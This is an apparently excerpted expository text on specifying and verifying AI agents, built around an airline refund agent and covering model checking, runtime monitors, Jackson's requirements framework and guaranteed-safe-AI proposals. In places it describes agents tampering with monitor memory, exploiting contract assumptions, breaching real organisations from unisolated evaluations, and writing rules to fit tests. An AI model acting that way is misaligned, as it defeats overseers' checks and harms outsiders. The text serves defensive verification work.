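To check that this is true of every port, the solver looks for a port that makes it false. Such a port must satisfy both port ≤ 1024 and port > 80. The number 81 does, so the verifier reports "Violated" and gives port = 81 as the counterexample. Any other whole number up to 1024 that is greater than 80 is also a counterexample, including 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. If the engineer changes the 80 to 1024, a counterexample would have to be both at most 1024 and greater than 1024. No number is both, so the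 expression is true of every port. The solver establishes this by reasoning about the inequalities, without trying each number.

*Büchi, Lindenbaum, Tarski* shows that model checking has the same structure as checking with a solver. The solver shows that no values describe a run with an error, and the model checker shows that the product of the program and an automaton that recognizes errors accepts no run.

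The same search can compare two versions of a rule. Google's example admits ports 80 and 443, but only in production:

(production and port = 80) or (production and port = 443)

An AI agent tidies this up and writes:

production and port = 80 or port = 443

In CEL, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the new version allows requests to port 443 everywhere. The verifier finds a request that the two versions treat differently, one to port 443 outside production.

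For larger policies, an engineer can state assumptions and a conclusion for the verifier to check. In another of Google's examples, a workload should be admitted only with approval or administrator rights. But the policy's first line admits every privileged workload in production, before the lines that check approval. The engineer assumes that there is no approval and that the user is not an administrator, and asserts that the policy rejects the workload. The verifier returns a counterexample, a privileged production workload from a user who belongs to no groups.

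#### The refund step as a constraint problem

A solver can also examine the refund step from the proof of rule 2. It has to find values for which the total refunded so far is within the price, the tool permits the next refund, and that refund takes the total above the price:

refunded ≤ paid, 0 ≤ a ≤ remaining, refunded + a > paid

The solver checks only a single step, not how the agent got there, so one solution to the constraints is the unreachable state that made the first inductive proof fail. Adding the condition remaining = paid − refunded leaves the constraints with no solution. The solver has then done the arithmetic of the induction, but someone still had to think of the condition.

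#### Verified, violated and inconclusive

"Verified" means that no input makes the rule fail, given any assumptions made. Those assumptions are worth checking, because if they contradict one another, no input meets them all and any conclusion follows. The result also covers only the rule, so if the surrounding program passes it the wrong port number, the rule may still admit a request that it should refuse.

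Google promises that every reported violation is a "100% real, reproducible bug". The reported input does get past the rule, but it may never occur. For example, if a firewall already blocks ports 81 to 1024, the gap in the port rule does no harm.

The verifier reports "Inconclusive" when a possible problem depends on a custom function that it can't translate. Users can also limit how deeply it examines nested data, such as lists of lists. This keeps the amount of computation manageable, but the result doesn't cover anything deeper than the limit. Like Google, Amazon offers such checks. Google's *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024) already listed formal verification among the features of Amazon's Cedar language.

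### Monitoring a run

A model checker checks whether all of a system's traces satisfy a property, while a monitor checks only the single trace it observes. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that monitoring is far easier for most logics. Monitoring also needs no description of the system, so it works on agents whose inner workings nobody can describe.

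A monitor checks a rule against the calls it has seen so far and gives one of the three verdicts of LTL₃. The rule holds if every continuation of those calls satisfies it, fails if none does, and is undecided otherwise.

On traces B and C, a monitor for rule 1 reports:

| Call | Trace B | Verdict on B | Trace C | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify | undecided | verify | undecided |
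| 2 | cancel | undecided | lookup | holds |
| 3 | refund | fails | cancel | holds |

The monitor can stop after trace C's second call, because nothing later can change the verdict. The monitor is the same three-state automaton that the model checker used, with the verdicts "undecided", "holds" and "fails" attached to its states.

Bauer and colleagues work through a rule of the same form for C++ programs. A C++ program sets up some of its objects before its main part starts, in an order that the language does not fix. If it starts a thread that early, the thread may use a lock that doesn't exist yet. The rule is therefore "no new thread until initialisation", written with the strong until. Its monitor has the same three states as the one for rule 1, which uses the weak until, because no finite beginning of a run is enough to tell the two operators apart.

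They also give a general way of building monitors:

1. Build one automaton for the formula and another for its negation.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which some infinite continuation could still succeed.
3. Run both automata on the observed calls. If the formula's automaton can no longer reach a marked state, the rule fails. If the negation's automaton can't, the rule holds. Otherwise the verdict is undecided.

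A monitor built this way reports "holds" or "fails" at the earliest call that determines the result. In the worst case, its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but for 54 formulas from real projects, the number of states was in the same range as the formula's length.

#### Rules that never get a verdict

Rule 3 stays undecided after every call in both traces. No number of further calls would decide it, because the agent can always still comply or cancel again without paying. Bauer and colleagues call the beginning of a trace "ugly" if no later calls can lead to a verdict, and for rule 3 even the empty trace is ugly.

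Such rules are common. The 54 formulas came from a set of 97, and the monitors for the other 43 consisted of a single state that always reports "undecided". (The paper elsewhere gives the number as 44.)

Monitors can also check some properties that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor can confirm or refute the strong version of rule 1, (¬refund) U lookup. For many safety properties, however, the best result a monitor can give is "undecided". A session that has refunded 95 on a 120 ticket may still break rule 2 with its next call, so the monitor for rule 2 can report "fails" but never "holds".

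One remedy is to check rules with "eventually" only after the agent's run has ended, as *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) does. Trace C then clearly breaks rule 3, but the customer may already have left without the money.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that sits between the agent and its tools can also intervene. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider found that if a monitor can only watch a run and halt it before a violation, every rule it can enforce is a safety property.

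1. The monitor sees one run and has no information about other possible runs. It can therefore enforce only rules that judge each run separately, which excludes rule 4.
2. The monitor can't see the future. If a run would be unacceptable were it to end now, the monitor has to prevent it from reaching this point, even if later calls might put things right. To enforce rule 3, it would have to block the cancellation in trace C, and with it the compliant trace A.
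3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many calls.

Rules 1 and 2 pass all three tests. On trace B, such a monitor allows verify and cancel, then halts the run before the refund. Rule 1 holds, but the customer has lost the seat and has not been refunded.

A monitor can still ensure compliance with rules 3 and 4 indirectly by enforcing a stricter rule. For example, if the agent can never read other customers' records, its answers can't depend on them. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information leaks work this way. However, a stricter rule also blocks harmless runs and, in the extreme case, blocks every run.

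Schneider's example from commerce is close to rule 3. After a seller accepts a payment, his automaton allows only delivery of the service. The airline's equivalent would block any call between a cancellation and its refund. However, the seller could still stop without delivering the service, and the agent could stop without issuing the refund.

A halting monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. Halting the program doesn't prevent a violation, because time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, halting does prevent a violation, because a halted program takes no more steps. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's setting to overcome several such limitations, mainly by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, like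 the passing of time.

#### Inserting, delaying and replacing actions

Schneider considers a milder monitor that reports the problem and lets the program try another step instead of halting it. In trace B, this monitor would reject the refund, and the agent could then look up the reservation and try again. This is better for the customer, but Schneider argues that it does not make any more rules enforceable.

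A monitor that can hold actions back or add its own enforces more rules, including some that are not safety properties. Suppose it holds every cancellation until the agent requests the matching refund, and carries out both together. If the agent hangs after cancel(7), the cancellation never takes effect. Every cancellation that reaches the airline's database comes with a refund, so rule 3 holds. The agent has to accept a reply such as "cancellation pending", because it needs some answer before it can request the refund.

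Alternatively, the monitor could pay any outstanding refund itself when a session ends. It would then need to determine the right amount and have permission to pay it, so a mistake in the monitor could cost the airline money.

#### What monitors take for granted

A monitor must observe every relevant action. If the agent can also issue travel vouchers, and the airline regards these as refunds, a monitor that watches only the refund tool will miss them. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to perform an action, some of them obscure, and that the monitor's definition must include them all. The agent must also have no way to change the monitor's memory. An agent with permission to edit that memory's files could change "not looked up" to "looked up" and issue a refund without doing the lookup.

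Monitors also use time and memory during the run, though usually little of either. The one for rule 1 only has to store which of three states it is in. Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but they found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan.

### Testing against a specification

A specification lets testers check a system without working out the expected result of each test. Bauer and colleagues describe a form of testing in which the tester supplies only inputs and a program called an oracle checks how the system responds. A monitor for rule 1 can serve as the oracle. The airline could then run the agent with thousands of simulated customers and check every trace. Elkoussy and Perez score language-model agents against temporal rules in a similar way.

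A failed test is strong evidence that the agent broke the rule, because the agent actually produced the trace. If the oracle expresses the rule correctly, the failure cannot be a false alarm of the kind a model checker may raise. An agent that chooses its words at random may not repeat the failure, so the tester has to keep the trace.

A pass shows only that the sampled runs complied. The gap in the port rule, for example, covers 944 of the 65,536 possible port numbers, or about 1.4%, so 50 ports drawn at random would all miss it nearly half the time. An engineer who thinks to test port 443 would find it immediately. Google is particularly concerned about AI agents that write rules to fit the existing tests, because such rules can pass every test and still fail in production.

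Testing can cover every possible session under strict conditions. Suppose the airline knows that its agent has at most five states, distinguishes only four kinds of message, and always makes the same call when it receives the same message in the same state. If the agent can break rule 1, it can do so within five calls, because the shortest path to a violation never repeats a state before the refund that breaks the rule. There are 1,024 sequences of five messages, and if the agent passes on all of them, it satisfies rule 1 in every session. Testers rarely have such a bound, and a language-model agent can distinguish an enormous number of situations because it takes the whole conversation into account.

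### The four procedures compared

| Procedure | What must be available | What it covers | What "yes" guarantees | What "no" guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A finite description of the agent and a temporal formula | Every run of the description | The agent always complies, if the description allows everything it can do | The description has a run that breaks the rule, though the agent may be unable to produce it |
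| Constraint solving | The rule itself, in a language that the solver can translate | Every input to one decision | No input that meets the assumptions defeats the rule | A particular input defeats the rule, though it may never occur |
| Monitoring | A view of every relevant call as the agent makes it | One run, up to the present | This run complies, however it continues | This run breaks the rule, however it continues |
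| Testing | An agent to run, test inputs and an oracle | The sampled runs | The sampled runs complied | The agent broke the rule at least once |

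## Behaviour, environment and requirement

Model checkers, solvers, monitors and tests all check the refund agent's calls, but a customer who cancels a flight wants money in her bank account. A payment provider and a bank must process the refund after the call, and a proof about the agent's program does not cover them.

In the 1990s Michael Jackson, a software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist, worked out how to reason about that gap. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic matters such as control. She concludes that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

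### Requirement, environment and specification

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls the programmed computer the machine, and the part of the world with which it interacts the environment. They share some events and states. When a lift's controller turns on the motor, the event belongs to both. A passenger who gives up waiting and leaves the lobby belongs only to the environment. Jackson then separates three kinds of statement:

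- A requirement, R, is a condition on the environment that the customer wants to make true by installing the machine.
- An environment assertion, E, is a condition on the environment that holds whatever the machine does.
- A specification, S, is a condition on the events and states that the machine and the environment share.

This "specification" is narrower than Wing's, which can describe anything. S describes only what happens at the interface, so a programmer can build the machine from S without knowing anything about lift shafts or banks. The three statements fit together if

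E, S ⊢ R

which means that one can derive R from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. Jackson insists on a derivation because the bare claim "if E and S hold, so does R" might be true only thanks to some fact that nobody wrote down. That claim would then be one more assertion about the environment, and someone would have to check it too.

In Jackson's main example, the customer wants the lift car to rise to a floor and stop there. The controller can't move the car directly. Under S, it sets the motor's direction to "up", switches the motor on, waits for the sensor at the floor to come on, and switches the motor off. E contains facts about the equipment:

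- With the motor on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can move only vertically in its shaft, from one floor to the next.
- The sensor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- When the motor goes off, a rising car travels another 8 inches and halts.

The sensor therefore comes on at 8.25 inches below the floor, the controller cuts the motor, and the car stops 0.25 inches below floor level. If a worn brake lets the car travel 12 inches instead of 8, the car stops 3.75 inches too high and passengers trip, even though the controller has met S exactly.

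For the refund agent, the statements could be:

- R: Every customer whose reservation the agent cancels gets the price back.
- S: After every cancellation, the agent sends the payment provider an instruction to pay the price into the account on file.
- E: The provider carries out every such instruction, and the account on file belongs to the customer.

R follows, and the derivation needs both parts of E. If the account on file belonged to the customer's former husband, the agent and the provider could both work correctly and still pay him.

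### What counts as a flight

A derivation manipulates symbols, so someone has to decide which events in the world each symbol stands for. Jackson does this with designations. A designation pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising the thing it denotes, such as:

Mother(x, y): x is the genetic mother of y.

If the rule were just "x is the mother of y", readers could not tell whether it included stepmothers and adoptive mothers. "Natural mother" would leave surrogacy unclear.

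Everyday nouns often make bad formal terms. Jackson gives the example of "flight" in a system for managing airline services. There is no reliable way to decide whether a cancelled flight is a flight, whether different planes can fly two legs of one flight, whether two flights can become one, or whether two planes can fly a busy shuttle flight at the same time. Jackson therefore designates planes, take-offs and landings instead, and uses them to define a "trip" as a take-off together with the same plane's next landing. The definition adds no new link to the world, because anyone can replace "trip" with the words that define it.

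An airline that promises refunds for cancelled flights would soon face Jackson's questions. If it merges two half-empty flights into one departure, it is unclear whether it owes half the passengers refunds.

"Refund" has the same problem. It could mean the agent sending an instruction, the provider accepting it, or money arriving in the customer's account. Under the airline's rules, a refund counts when the payment goes through, but the agent sees only the provider's reply. If the provider accepts the instruction but the bank returns the money two days later because the customer has closed the account, the database still shows a refund of 120.

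Jackson traces part of an accident to this kind of confusion. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson thinks the lack of a clear designation for "valve shut" made the mistake easy.

He also uses the example of a warehouse. The term "expected stock" needs only a definition, as the sum of all recorded deliveries and withdrawals, whereas "actual stock" needs its own designation because it is what someone finds by counting. Saying that the two agree is an assertion about the world, and theft makes it false. The airline's recorded refunds and the money its customers have received can differ in the same way, for instance if the connecting code sends an instruction twice.

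No recognition rule is perfect. Jackson asks only that a rule be good enough for the system's working life, and he accepts that a claim about meeting a requirement can't be more accurate than the designations it depends on.

### Specifications that no machine can meet

A customer might want a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Jackson finds this requirement easy to formalise but impossible to satisfy with ordinary lift equipment. The controller can detect that someone pressed the button for floor 9 and perhaps that someone left at floor 4, but not whether they were the same person. Meeting the requirement means changing the environment, for example by giving every passenger an electronic pass, and Jackson considers that a different job from developing software.

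An airline that wanted its agent to refund only passengers who are really ill would face the same obstacle, because the agent can read a doctor's note but can't observe the illness. Designers usually handle this by adding a further assumption. In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) gives the example of a door that should open only for authorised people. The computer senses only a password, so the designer assumes that authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. Easterbrook expects this assumption to hold in an office but fail in a care home whose residents share passwords because they forget them.

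Even if the machine can observe every event, a specification may still be impossible to meet. Take a session of at least two steps in which the agent decides at the start whether to grant a refund, and the customer decides at the next step whether to complain:

grant ↔ X complain

The sign ↔ means "exactly when", so the agent must grant the refund exactly when the customer is about to complain. The formula is consistent, since a grant followed by a complaint satisfies it. But no agent can guarantee it, because a customer can always complain after being refused a refund and stay silent after being granted one.

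Such a formula is unrealisable. The machine controls some of the atoms and the environment controls the rest. A specification is realisable if there is a rule for choosing the machine's next action from the events so far such that every resulting trace satisfies the specification, whatever the environment does. This is a stronger condition than consistency, which requires only that at least one trace satisfies the specification.

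Similarly, Jackson says programmers must be able to reduce S to two kinds of instruction. One requires the machine to cause an event e within a set time once a condition c holds, and the other forbids the machine to allow e while c holds. The machine must control e, and c may depend only on past shared events. The customer's complaint lies in the future, so it can't serve as c.

In 1957 Alonzo Church raised the problem of constructing such a machine automatically, which computer scientists call synthesis. In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed how to solve it for LTL. Their method treats the specification as a game between the machine and the environment, and either constructs a machine that always wins or establishes that none exists. In the worst case it takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, so practical tools often restrict the formulas they accept.

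Synthesis also exposes requirements that depend on someone else's cooperation. Let "request" mean that the customer with reservation 7 asks for a refund, and "paid" that the provider pays it. The formula G (request → F paid) is unrealisable, because the provider controls the payment and might never make it. The agent needs an assumption about the provider, namely that every instruction eventually leads to a payment:

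G (instruct → F paid) → G (request → F paid)

This is realisable, by an agent that sends an instruction after each request.

### Contracts and false assumptions

Together, the assumption and the guarantee form an assume-guarantee contract. A component meets its contract if every trace it can produce that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. The two companies can work separately because the airline can verify its agent without seeing the provider's code.

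If the assumption fails, the contract requires nothing of the agent. If the provider loses the instruction and never pays, the left side of the formula is false, so the whole formula is true whatever the agent does. The agent could tell the customer that her money has arrived, or stop answering her, and still meet its contract.

A synthesis algorithm can build an agent that exploits this. If the assumption is that the provider pays every instruction, the agent can send one with an impossible account number. The provider can't pay it, so the assumption fails and the agent satisfies the formula without paying anyone. Jackson's definition of E excludes such an assumption, because E has to hold whatever the machine does. The airline can fix the problem by assuming only that the provider pays every *valid* instruction, and by checking that the agent sends valid ones.

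Designers can also add a weaker guarantee for when the assumption fails. For example, the agent could alert a clerk if no confirmation arrives within five days. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), a set of university course slides, gives the example of traffic lights. Where power cuts are common, a battery can make the lights flash red in all directions, so that drivers treat the junction as a stop sign. The slides recommend considering how likely and how serious the failure of each assumption would be, then deciding whether the system should detect it. Each fallback also depends on an assumption, such as that the battery is charged or that the clerk reads alerts.

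Engineers can chain contracts by using the provider's guarantee as the agent's assumption, but the reasoning becomes circular if the provider's contract also assumes the agent's guarantee. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport show that circular reasoning can work for safety properties and fail for liveness properties. Suppose the agent promises to send no wrong amount as long as the provider has reported no wrong balance, and the provider promises to report no wrong balance as long as the agent has sent no wrong amount. Neither can be the first to make a mistake, so neither makes one. But suppose the agent promises to send its instruction eventually if the provider eventually sends a code, and the provider promises to send the code eventually if the instruction eventually comes. Both can wait forever without breaking a promise, leaving the customer without her money.

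### From a proof to an outcome

To conclude from a proof that customers will get their money, the airline needs four premises:

1. E is true of the world.
2. The agent meets S.
3. R follows from E and S.
4. R is what matters.

Easterbrook divides the checks in a similar way. In verification, developers check that the program satisfies its specification, and that the specification satisfies the requirements if the stated facts about the world hold. In validation, they check that they have understood the requirements and those facts. Validation therefore covers both whether R expresses what the airline wants and whether E is true.

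#### Whether R follows

If all three statements are formal, a program can check the derivation, so this premise can be the most certain of the four. Informal derivations can fail because someone relied on a fact without writing it down. Godfrey and colleagues describe a level crossing whose gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing. The controller lowers the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. The requirement follows only if the engineer adds that the gate closes within 10 seconds and that trains travel slower than 72 kilometres per hour, so they take more than 10 seconds to cover the 200 metres. If the engineer writes these assumptions down, the railway can check them before it introduces faster trains.

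Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* adds that the premises must be consistent with one another, since with an impossible E one could prove that customers get their money whatever the specification says.

#### Whether the agent meets S

A proof can establish this premise for ordinary software, as long as the unverified code and hardware around it behave as the proof assumes. For a language-model agent, whether a proof is possible depends on what S requires. A guarded refund tool can ensure that no payment precedes a lookup, whatever the model does. The airline would need ordinary code to send the instruction after a cancellation if it wanted to prove that one always follows. If S also requires the agent to explain the refund politely, that part can't be proved, because nobody has a formula for it. Godfrey and colleagues point out that for learned systems S becomes informal, along with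 the description of the environment.

#### Whether E is true

The slides distinguish proving things about a model from proving that the model is correct, which takes observation. How much observation E needs depends on its contents. Van Lamsweerde separates properties that hold by natural law from hypotheses that merely happen to hold, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. A third group is expectations about how people will behave, and the developers may have to write procedures for people to follow before these come true.

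He recommends negating each assumption and looking for circumstances that would make the negation true. His example is a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the driver wants to start. The controller senses only the engine, so the designer assumes that the engine speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator. But air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the car could release its brake when nobody intends to drive. He suggests ruling out that case or giving the driver a button.

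The same search quickly finds problems for the refund agent: the customer may have closed the account, a fraud filter may hold the payment, or the provider may deduct a fee. Other assumptions stop being true because the system exists. Perhaps only customers used to know their reservation numbers, but once an agent pays anyone who has one, thieves have a reason to collect them. Jackson therefore wants E to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and warns that traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict.

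Researchers have worked for decades on capturing knowledge about a system's surroundings, but doing so is still not routine. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 75 papers and found recurring difficulties in acquiring, formalising and maintaining this knowledge.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out when each braking device could work:

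| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings) | Compressed shock absorbers at both main landing gears, with a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or wheels at both turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Compressed shock absorbers at both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes, normal mode | Wheels at both main landing gears turning faster than 80% of a computed reference speed |

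The crew had heard warnings of wind shear and approached about 20 knots faster than the speed recommended for the aircraft's weight. They banked to the right against a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear's recorded contact came nine seconds later, with 1,275 metres of runway left. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, and the wheel brakes started about four seconds after that. The aircraft ran off the runway at 72 knots.

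In Jackson's terms, R was that pilots can use the reversers when the aircraft is on the runway, and S was the condition in the table. A designer can derive R from S only by assuming that an aircraft on the runway has compressed both shock absorbers. For nine seconds that assumption was false, so the reversers stayed locked, as S required, and the crew could not override them.

According to the official report, the reversers did not depend on the wheels, although water on the runway did weaken the braking later in the landing. Teachers of software engineering often tell the story differently. In the slides by Godfrey and colleagues, the reversers unlock only when the wheels turn, and the wheels slid on water instead of turning. Van Lamsweerde also suggests that a false assumption about turning wheels may have been responsible. Both versions involve a false assumption, but an engineer who believed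 the classroom version would correct the wrong assumption.

The case is also weaker evidence against the design than it first appears. The commission named the crew's decisions and actions as the cause, and listed the design of the braking system and gaps in the manual among the things that affected those actions. The crew landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit and did not go around when they still could. At the average deceleration it achieved, the aircraft would have needed about 310 more metres of runway to stop. It covered 755 metres between the two touchdowns, so earlier braking might have saved it, though the wings were still carrying part of its weight.

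In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the flight manual's account of the brakes into a formal notation devised by Lamport, which helped to identify ambiguities and omissions. This is a good way to examine a description of S, but engineers need measurements from real landings to find out how the shock absorbers behave when an aircraft lands fast and tilted.

### Test environments that were not isolated

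To test what AI agents can do in cyber-security, developers often let them attack computers set up for the purpose. Such a test is safe for everyone else if the agent cannot reach anything outside it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In the same month, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

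A rule that lets an agent attack whatever it finds is reasonable in a sealed environment, but if there is a way out, the agent could follow the rule perfectly and still harm outsiders. Isolation is also a poor assumption to include in E when the agent is good at finding weaknesses. E has to hold whatever the machine does, and an agent that can break out of its test environment can make the assumption false.

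### Verifying systems that learn

*Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry (first circulated in 2016, published in revised form in 2022), describes the wider problem. A verifier traditionally takes descriptions of a system and its environment, along with a property, and decides whether the system and environment together satisfy that property. All three are hard to supply for AI systems.

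The designers of a self-driving car can't know in advance how many people it will share the road with or what those people will intend to do. The traditional assumption that an unknown environment can do anything fails here, because another driver could always swerve into the car and the verifier would reject every design. But if the designers rule out too much of what other drivers might do, the proof won't apply to real traffic.

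Seshia and his colleagues suggest using an algorithm to identify the assumptions the guarantee depends on, and having the system monitor them as it runs. The refund agent could do this by checking for a confirmation of each payment. In the Warsaw data, the recorded height above the ground was zero at every point listed for the nine seconds before the left gear registered, so a monitor could in principle have detected the conflict. But detecting a conflict helps only if the system has a safe action available and enough time to take it.

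The learned part of the system is difficult for different reasons. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible values, so no verifier can go through them one by one. No formula defines which of those images contain a pedestrian, either. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a requirement on the whole system, for example that the car keep a safe distance from obstacles. Engineers can then work backwards to what the vision component has to get right, which in Jackson's terms means writing the requirement (R) before they know the specification (S).

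### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) turns this way of thinking into a programme for advanced AI in general. Seshia and Wing are among its 17 authors. The approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

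The world model corresponds to E and the safety specification to R. The certificate can be a proof that nothing unacceptable happens, or a proven upper limit on the probability that something unacceptable does. The paper ranks the options for a world model from having none, through learned simulators, to models formally linked to the laws of physics.

The approach can work without proofs about the inside of a neural network. A language model could propose a refund with a proof that the total refunded stays within the price, and a small checker could execute only calls with valid proofs. The total would then stay within the price even if the language model were unreliable or malicious, as long as the world model was right.

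In August 2024, Andrew Dickson disputed this hope in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He argued that proofs are about symbols, so at best they give guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods. In his view, the threats that worry people most are too complex to model, and even with a model, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to use it. He also doubted that advances in AI would help much before it was too late.

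For example, proving that a machine that synthesizes DNA to order never produces anything harmful would require a world model that predicts what any sequence might do inside a human body, and biologists have no such model.

Defenders of the programme can accept that a proof covers only the world model, because the paper defines its guarantees relative to that model. In 2025 Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, replied to Dickson and other critics that the approach can be valuable in bounded applications without a model of everything. Bridge designers, similarly, use simple models with generous safety margins instead of tracking atoms.

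A stricter S can also reduce what E has to contain. If the DNA machine makes only sequences from an approved list, the proof no longer needs a theory of the human body, only evidence about the sequences on the list. If the refund agent can pay only into the account that originally paid for the ticket, the airline no longer has to trust the account on file. Godfrey and colleagues give the extreme example of steel walls that pop up when the traffic light is red, so nobody has to assume that drivers obey it. These restrictions make the systems less useful, since researchers can't use the DNA machine to make harmless new sequences, and the refund agent can't refund a customer who has closed her old account. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against a general-purpose agent, which has no short list of permitted actions.

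Proofs take far less effort than when Dickson wrote, as the four-week verification of Signal's protocol code shows. This weakens his doubt that AI would help in time, but mainly for software. The Signal proof needed a description of a processor, and Jackson notes that engineers build computers carefully so that people can rely on the manual's description of them. The rest of the environment has no such manual, and faster proving does not produce a reliable description of it.

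David Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, have since started to build parts of the programme it proposes. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed around world models and proofs for bounded uses such as electricity grids. In late 2025 the agency shifted its emphasis from training specialised AI systems to the modelling and verification tools, because general-purpose AI was improving quickly enough to use them. Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to develop an AI system that would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, so that software could block actions that are too risky. Such estimates could cover situations for which nobody has written a world model, but they come without a proof.

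## Specifying an agent's beliefs, goals and obligations

The refund agent can make a sensible decision and still pay the wrong person if the airline's records are wrong. Some specifications therefore define a correct choice by what the agent believed when it chose. Others specify the agent's goals or its obligations to someone.

Suppose the airline refunds a ticket if it has cancelled the flight, so a claim for a flight that flew is invalid. The agent believes whatever the flight's record shows. With B for "the agent believes", the airline could adopt either of these rules:

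- World rule: G (refund → ¬invalid). The agent never refunds an invalid claim.
- Belief rule: G (refund → ¬B invalid). The agent never refunds a claim it believes invalid.

The rules give opposite verdicts on these two runs:

| What happened to the flight | What the record shows | Agent's action | World rule | Belief rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It flew | Cancelled | Refund | broken | kept |
| The airline cancelled it | Flew | Refund | kept | broken |

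A clerk's mistake misled the agent in the case where the flight flew. In the case where the airline had cancelled the flight, the agent ignored its record and was right by chance. An airline should use the belief rule if it wants to know whether the agent decides as a careful employee would, given the same records.

However, an agent that never opens a record has no beliefs about any flight, so it can refund every claim without breaking the belief rule. The stricter rule G (refund → B valid) prevents this by requiring the agent to believe a claim is valid when it refunds it, not merely to lack the belief that it is invalid.

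In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) recommend checking beliefs in this way for systems such as satellites and cars. They replace "always not bad" with "always believes not bad". They paraphrase this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but the formula is stricter, because an agent with no belief either way violates it.

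The advantage is that nobody has to model the real world. A model checker gives the agent every possible combination of incoming information and examines what it chooses. The guarantee then covers the agent's decisions and not their effects. To get back to effects, the airline has to add an assumption about its records:

G (refund → B valid), G (B valid → valid) ⊢ G (refund → valid)

The assumption that whatever the agent believes valid is valid depends on clerks and databases.

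### Logics of belief, desire and intention

In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions play their own part in reasoning about what to do, and that beliefs and desires can't replace them. His view shaped a family of logics and a family of programs. Wooldridge and Ciancarini, in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, name the Procedural Reasoning System as the first agent architecture built explicitly on beliefs, desires and intentions. Its applications included an air-traffic control system tested at Sydney airport.

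Rao and Georgeff gave the three notions a formal semantics in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991). At each moment an agent considers a set of worlds possible, and it believes a statement if the statement is true in all of them. Before the refund agent looks up a flight, it may consider two worlds possible, one where the flight flew and one where it did not. If the ticket cost 120 in both, the agent believes that it cost 120 but has no belief about whether the flight flew.

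Each world is a tree that branches wherever the agent has a choice, such as between paying and refusing. Separate worlds, rather than branches within one world, represent what the agent does not know.

Goals and intentions work the same way, each with its own set of worlds. Every world the agent considers possible must contain a goal world, which is the same tree with some branches removed. This prevents the agent from adopting a goal it believes it cannot achieve. Every goal world must in turn contain an intention world.

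An agent can still have goal worlds that match nothing it considers possible, so it need not intend every side effect it expects. Someone who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts may intend the filling without intending the pain. In Rao and Georgeff's semantics, she has an additional goal world in which the filling is painless. Pain is not a goal because a goal must hold in all her goal worlds. Similarly, the refund agent can intend to pay a customer without intending to reduce the airline's profits.

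When belief is defined through possible worlds, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI*, call this the problem of logical omniscience. An agent that believed all the airline's fare rules would also believe the correct answer to every question they settle, however long the calculation. Storing beliefs as a list of sentences avoids this, but the logic then no longer provides natural inferences between beliefs, goals and intentions. Researchers continue to extend these logics. For example, *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (2025) combines belief and desire with branching time.

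### A formula with belief, ability and probability

Fisher, Dennis and Hepple, in *Modular Multi-Agent Design* (2009), combine several of these notions in one example:

(Bᵢ ◇φ ∧ Aᵢ ○φ) ⇒ P⁰·⁷ ◇φ

- φ is any statement, for example "the customer has her refund".
- ◇ means "eventually", like F in the earlier formulas, and ○ means "next", like X.
- Bᵢ ◇φ means that agent i believes φ will eventually be true.
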